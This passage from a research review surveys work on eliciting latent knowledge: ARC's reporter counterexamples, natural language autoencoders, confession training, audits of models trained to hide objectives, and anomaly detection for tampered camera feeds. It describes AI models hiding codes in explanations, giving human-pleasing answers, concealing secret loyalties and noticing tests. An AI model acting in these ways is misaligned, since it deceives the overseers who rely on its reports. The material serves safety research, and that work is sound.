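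*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids the problem by using secrets the experimenters didn't plant. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers put 90 questions on such subjects to two Qwen3 models. Three methods worked best at eliciting truthful answers: letting the model continue plain text outside the chat format, showing it examples of honest answers, and training it on unrelated honest answers. When asked whether its own reply was false, a censored model detected lies almost as well as an uncensored model could.

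Real concealment therefore isn't necessarily harder to undo than artificial concealment. But none of these secrets involves an ontology mismatch. People already use the words "gold", "female" and "Tiananmen", so the experiments can't show whether a reporter could report a fact that humans have no word for.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

The largest group of winners in ARC's 2022 contest wanted to reward a reporter for helping a second AI, usually by letting that AI guess the predictor's activations. Four years later, Anthropic trained something very similar. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. The measure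 of success is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation),

which is 0 for a method that always guesses the mean and 1 for a perfect copy. The pair first practised on summaries of text, which brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training on the models Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the descriptions became more informative along the way.

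ARC's counterexample to this strategy was a reporter that hides a code in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Any of these changes should destroy a code that depends on wording or order, but the rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, and this drop in quality didn't grow during training. The code that the breaker predicted didn't appear in this test, which may be partly because a penalty kept the descriptions close to ordinary English.

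ARC's subtler version hides the code in false but believable details, and there is some sign of this. The descriptions contain many false claims, and training barely changed the rate. For example, the description of a passage about a Korean dynasty might name the wrong historical source. Deleting true claims harmed the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, as a builder would hope. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting irrelevant ones. The related false claims therefore carry some information about the activation, so the training objective does not favor removing them. This looks more like vagueness about details than a learned code.

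The descriptions can also reveal information the model doesn't state. In one test, a user asks for an odd number while the system prompt states that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward, but the descriptions refer to it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation from it and pushed the model in the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it shows that the description refers to something the model uses.

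Beliefs are harder to check. The descriptions often suggest that Opus 4.6 suspects a test, even when it doesn't say so. This happens more in real tests than in ordinary use, and less when the researchers make a test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the activation merely registered that the prompt looked artificial. Shiller's distinction between what a predictor believes and what it merely represents is now a practical problem here.

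Another question is whether the describing model reads the model under study or guesses. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the real problem with the human simulator is that it works out answers itself instead of looking at the predictor, so its abilities don't extend beyond the questions it was trained on. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a describing model built from the same base as the model under study tends to reason in the same way. It may therefore guess correctly without any reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five of their main tests.

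Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed a test that takes this into account. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essayist, phrasing each question in 32 ways. They gave the model either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading that text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every phrasing.

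This fits ARC's idea of latent knowledge well. Guessing a writer's background helps the model predict the next word, but it can't reliably report that information. The result may not last. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions much more accurately from the text alone, so it would need a different test. The describing model may also have added some inferences of its own.

Longer training made some of the descriptions less useful. Hints about how the model was solving a maths problem, or about when a book was written, became more common early in training and then declined, although the rebuilt activations kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such facts contribute little to the rebuilding, and note that a description could satisfy the objective just by repeating the original text. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate when done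 briefly at the end of training, but vague when done throughout. A builder who rewards usefulness as a proxy for honesty therefore has to know when to stop, and in ELK there would be no known correct answers to judge that by.

### Teaching models to confess

The easiest reporter to build is the model itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit factual mistakes they have just made. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives, which their training hadn't covered. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead gives the model a second, honest persona with access to the same internal states, which reports on the first.

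The breaker would predict that a model trained to admit errors that people can catch will admit only those. The trained models also admitted hidden objectives, which is evidence against this prediction, but the test was not demanding. A system prompt had told the models to keep their objective secret, and *Spilling the Beans* acknowledges that this may be a weak incentive. The method also works only if the model can describe its objective, and a model may learn to pursue something it cannot describe.

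Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests harder in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 unwelcome habits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator did best with tools that only converse with the model. Several tools that looked good when tested alone didn't help the investigator much. According to the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language*, 89% of models gave at least one correct description of their own behaviour under a later method called introspection adapters. That is a generous standard, since an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to pick the correct description out of several.

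### What success with today's models is worth

No number of successful experiments can refute a claim about every possible predictor. ARC cares most about cases where the predictor knows things no person does, but an experimenter who can mark the reporter's answers isn't testing such a case. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may therefore pass every available test and fail silently in its intended uses, such as catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

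Someone who cares about the odds can reply that success still has to count for something. Suppose a critic starts out thinking it equally likely that reporters will generalise honestly and that they will end up imitating people. If an experiment would succeed 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, each success multiplies the odds of imitation by 60/90, or two thirds. After five independent successes, the odds are

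(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13 to 1,

and the probability of imitation has fallen from 50% to about 12%.

The breaker disputes the 60%. If reporters start imitating people only once the questions go beyond what people can judge, the experiments would succeed 90% of the time in both cases and the probability would stay at 50%. Experiments that share a weakness, such as secrets with ordinary English names, also aren't independent, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one. Failures are easier to interpret. If a reporter follows a character's opinion on school maths problems, that result gives no reason to expect better answers to questions that nobody can mark.

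The dispute therefore depends on whether the difficulty appears gradually or all at once. If it appears gradually, a reporter should already do slightly worse on questions only experts can answer than on questions anyone can answer. Researchers can measure this by training a reporter on laypeople's labels and grading it against experts' answers. They could also use questions nobody can answer yet but somebody will soon be able to check, such as the results of experiments still under way. If a reporter correctly reported the model's forecasts on these questions when experts expected otherwise, imitation of today's experts couldn't explain its success.

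## What became of the defeated proposals

A proposal defeated by a counterexample in ARC's game could be revived in three ways. ARC might withdraw the counterexample, or someone might show that it contradicts itself. Someone might revise the proposal so that the counterexample no longer defeats it. Or researchers might use the proposal anyway because they doubt that the counterexample describes their models.

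| Proposal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | Used anyway, for probes and activation oracles |
| Reward reporters that help another AI | Used anyway, in natural language autoencoders |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | Used anyway, in training without human labels |
| Penalise size and computation | Partly repaired, but only on paper |
| Ask why a reporter is consistent | Never defeated, and developed into anomaly detection |

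ARC doesn't seem to have withdrawn any of its main counterexamples. The report by Christiano and colleagues, ARC's late-2022 post on gliders, and its researchers' accounts of their work from 2026 contain no retraction. Those are the most likely places for one, but ARC also argued with builders in long forum threads and in its contest judgements, and a concession there would be easy to miss. The closest known cases are minor. Christiano gave up his story about simulating every atom, then replaced it with one that fails in the same way, and a respondent accepted exceptions to a footnote about correlations. Neither change rescued a proposal. ARC had turned to other methods by the end of 2022, so the lack of later retractions is weak evidence that the counterexamples were good.

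Practical uses are much easier to find. Training on easy questions was defeated in the first round, but it is now an ordinary way to train a probe. Researchers who use it still don't treat the problem as solved. When Anthropic explained why its automated alignment agent worked on failures that have public benchmarks, it gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. The published uses are mostly experiments and audits in which people can check at least some of the answers, which is very different from letting a reporter approve plans that nobody can judge.

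### Getting a translator out of a bad reporter

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful than their list of rejected strategies suggests. At first they thought the core of the problem was to find any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques could do this in the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure whether there was one fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical flaws in particular methods. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they thought nobody had yet described a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

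Their most concrete repair plan combines the penalties with imitative generalization, so that people play the training game and later use the information they were given to answer truthfully. The example of the robber who disables the camera early shows why this might work. The bad reporter in that example contains most of a direct translator, because the penalties rewarded learning to translate. It answers wrongly because it takes the shortcut of saying "yes" once the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe.

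Ordinary training mixes the dictionary and the shortcut in one network. If people play the game instead, the search should give them both, and they can then use the dictionary and ignore the shortcut. A trained network can't change its purpose in this way, because training selected it only for its score.

The plan works only if people can tell the two parts apart. A breaker could suppose that the dictionary entry labeled "diamond in the room" means "the diamond is in the room, or the owner will think it is". This entry would save time in training, and people who trusted its label would repeat the reporter's mistake.

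Other repairs, including the circuit priors of 2022 and ARC's idea of a dictionary that fills itself in, were also never put into practice. Each requires the breaker to assume more about the predictor, and none has been proven to always work.

### One honest reporter out of many

Christiano and colleagues also considered what they would do if somebody handed them a powerful AI and gave them unrealistically little time to prepare. They would use many of the defeated proposals at once. They would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if even one of them reported tampering.

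The reason for trusting a lone alarm is that reporters tend to fail in one direction. A reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards is probably giving answers close to what a person would believe, and a person wouldn't believe in tampering that nobody can see. If nineteen reporters answer that the diamond is safe and one answers that the camera is showing a fake, the lone answer is more likely to reflect the predictor's latent knowledge.

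A builder with such an ensemble doesn't have to know which penalty is right. In the earlier comparison with a lookup table, the translator scored best only if the weight on speed lay within a certain range. If the builder trains reporters at a dozen different weights, only one weight needs to fall in that range. Christiano and colleagues suggest also varying the architecture, the training algorithm and the definition of complexity. Some reporters would learn from unusually careful labels and others from cases designed to be hard for a simulator. The builder would also withhold some data from the predictor, so that it couldn't reliably predict what the human judges were capable of.

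Suppose that each reporter has a 30% chance of being honest. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of ten is honest would be

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The reporters aren't independent. If the predictor's concepts are very hard to translate, all ten may fail for the same reason, and Canavan and colleagues found that combining detectors helped only partly. False alarms also add up. If each of 20 reporters independently flags 1% of safe plans, the owner loses about 18% of them. The argument also fails if someone trains the reporters to produce alarming reports, or to differ just for the sake of variety, because a lone alarm is then very weak evidence of a problem.

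ARC expected this approach to break down for large enough models that learn while they run. For example, a predictor might train a small model of its own to simulate how objects in the vault collide. The reporter couldn't read this inner model's knowledge without solving a miniature version of ELK for each new input. A reporter trained to score well might instead train an inner reporter to say what people would say. Christiano and colleagues had only tentative ideas about how to prevent this.

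The ensemble helps if the likelihood of failure matters. Each counterexample still applies to the reporter it was meant for, but the breaker now has to defeat all the reporters in the same world. All of them failing together is much less likely than any one failing, but the nine features of the contest let a breaker assume much of that joint failure.

### Reasons for consistency

In 2021, ARC was most excited about an approach that it hadn't defeated. The direct translator and the human simulator can both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. Suppose the owner expects that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor connects the two facts, while the human simulator's fit because it searches for a story that agrees with what people expect.

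Christiano and colleagues think of a reason as a way of checking that a model has some property. The crudest reason, which they call "just because", is to run the model on many inputs and see whether the property holds. A better reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight connects them.

Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or one that depends on the predictor and not on the reporter. A more principled option is to treat the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's concepts to the human's. Then

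odds of H after seeing the reason = odds before × P(such a reason | H) / P(such a reason | a random reporter).

If one in a million random reporters would be correct, the last ratio must be well above a million before anyone should trust the reporter. A simulator's consistency is weak evidence, because its search would have produced consistent answers whether or not H was true.

ARC admitted that all this was vague and that it couldn't say exactly what a reason was. So the approach survived partly because the breaker had so little to attack.

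### Finding gliders

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which turned this idea into a research programme. Its companion post, *Finding gliders in the game of life*, works through an example.

Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal of the grid, and each records at every step whether its cell is alive. Scientists who see only these readings notice that B often fires 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if the two were independent the pattern would occur on

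0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

of steps. It occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it is. (It is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.)

They train a model to predict the readings, which it does by simulating the grid. They then look inside it for a *heuristic argument*, an estimate that treats quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. If every cell is independent, the pattern should occur on only 0.0001% of steps. But the five cells of a glider also appear by chance at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell, and usually nothing blocks the glider. Adding this raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is still too low but is 40 times the first estimate and accounts for much of the surprise.

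A computer can also use the argument as a test. When the pattern turns up in a new case, the computer can check whether those five cells appeared and whether their path was clear. If not, something else caused the pattern. Nobody has to recognise the five cells as a glider, so the method might work with arguments far too long for a person to read.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags cases that the usual explanation for a pattern doesn't cover. In the vault, the pattern is that the camera keeps showing a diamond. On training data without tampering, the predictor forecasts this because it represents a diamond that stays where it is. When it forecasts the same picture because of a fake screen, that explanation no longer applies, and the owner gets a warning.

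The owner now asks whether the picture of the diamond came about in the normal way, rather than where the diamond is. No reporter has to translate the predictor's concepts into human words, so the length of the dictionary doesn't matter, and no trained reporter can turn out to be a human simulator. But the builder needs training data free of hidden tampering, a way to find explanations, and a way to decide whether an explanation covers a new case. The Alignment Research Center called finding explanations "a relatively unambitious interpretability goal", and argued that if it proved intractable, interpretability in general would have a serious problem.

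ARC had first hoped to use the simplest argument that explains most of the training data. By late 2022 it thought this approach worked better than its other penalties on reporters, but not always. Applying its worst-case standard, ARC again rejected a proposal it ranked above the alternatives and looked for another approach.

### New hard cases

A good explanation may also cover cases that should count as abnormal. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the other 0.01%. A complete explanation includes both, so it would treat an acorn as normal. In the vault, the acorn might correspond to a kind of tampering that occurred a few times in training without anybody noticing.

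ARC responds by looking for *any* argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation but leaves out the new case. If the new case is an acorn, an explanation that omits acorns still accounts for 99.99% of the correlation, so the detector raises an alarm.

The same trick can raise an alarm about anything, even an ordinary glider. The glider's grid will have some irrelevant property, X, that only one training case in 10,000 shares. The explanation can then be split into "gliders travel from A to B when X is true" and "gliders travel from A to B when X is false". The second part alone still explains about 99.99% of the correlation, but it doesn't cover the new case. ARC hoped to prevent this with one of two rules, neither of which it had worked out. The first would require that an argument which never uses the absence of X also count for cases where X is present. The second would start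 from one explanation and consider only its parts.

The *glider gun*, a machine that produces one glider after another, causes a different problem. These are real gliders, but in the explanation gliders form by chance at the start, so the detector flags them as anomalies. It would also flag an AI that protects the diamond by some method it never used in training. ARC accepted that a detector that rejected every unusual glider might be useful but wouldn't solve ELK. In a comment on the post, Vaniver made a related objection, that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons".

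ARC proposed handling glider guns by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. An explanation would have to cover both the correlation in training and the separate facts that A fired and B fired in the new case. If a gun produced the glider, any explanation of why B fired should include a glider passing along the diagonal, so the case would count as normal. If A and B fired for unrelated reasons, separate explanations would be enough, and the alarm would sound. ARC wanted to be able to recognise a real strawberry on a plate even if the AI had fought a military campaign to deliver it, but it wasn't sure that this approach would work, or what a correlation in a single case means in general.

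Critics who found ARC's earlier predictors far-fetched have more reason to take glider guns seriously. They are much less speculative than a scrambled human simulator, because a useful AI will certainly do new things, and an alarm that goes off each time is of little use even if the AI has no alien concepts.

Researchers have tried simpler detectors on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) found none that was effective across all models and tasks, and concluded that the techniques might suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for higher-stakes ones. Since ARC has no general method for finding its explanations, the paper tested practical substitutes rather than the full proposal.

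### From latent knowledge to sampling

A visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK had made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By the end of 2025, the visitor reports, ARC had organised its work around the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that for any type of network, some method that analyses the network's workings can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs, on average across networks with random weights.

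The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a method of this kind *mechanistic*, meaning that it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, uses prime factors to illustrate how such methods differ from others. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, the total is 40.

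- Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, and estimates 40 / 1,000 = 0.04.
- A mechanistic estimate might assume that the scores average zero and are unrelated. It counts only what it has checked, and gives 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

In ELK, an owner who trusts a reporter because it was right about easy questions is judging it from a sample, and the human simulator is an example of how this can go wrong.

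The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, but trained networks are harder. *Low probability estimation* describes an attempt by Jacob Hilton's team at ARC to estimate the chance of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling, but the best methods that didn't use them did better. The team then turned to simpler random networks. ARC's blog describes progress in 2025 as the fastest that one researcher had seen there since 2022, but this was on problems far simpler than the vault.

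Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher describes the main aim as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then training it until the estimate is acceptably low. He would still like to distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. But he writes that nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

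In the contest, ARC rejected entries using one of the strangest counterexamples, a reporter scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code. The counterexample has outlasted the proposals it defeated, and the same worry now applies to whole networks, since no analysis of a finished model would work if its weights were scrambled. ARC's answer is to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. A critic can still doubt that gradient descent would ever scramble a network, but the possibility has shaped what ARC is trying to build.

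### The forecasts

In 2021 Christiano gave a 50% chance that worst-case ELK could be solved and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to qualitatively change ARC's picture. ARC did change its approach within the year. Whether that counts as major progress is a matter of judgement, but on a strict reading it doesn't, because the new approach left its central step undefined, and it was still undefined in 2026. Christiano's forecast had made that the more likely outcome. Whether worst-case ELK can be solved is still an open question. Nobody has solved it, and the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't cover training that penalises a reporter's internal workings.

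In *returning to arc*, published in 2026 when he became executive director again, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. This estimate is for whether ARC can find and apply explanations of trained networks before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, so it isn't a drop from his earlier 50%, which was for whether a solution exists. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. A footnote adds that explanations should help people define goals by the causes of what they observe, which is the part closest to ELK, and that ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently.

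The same post gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That leaves a 70–80% chance that they won't, although Christiano thinks developers could still apply them badly enough to fail. The estimate covers far more than reporters, so it isn't the probability of a human simulator. But Christiano proposed many of the counterexamples himself, and the estimate fits what he said about them from the start, that a strategy can lose the game and still be more likely than not to work.
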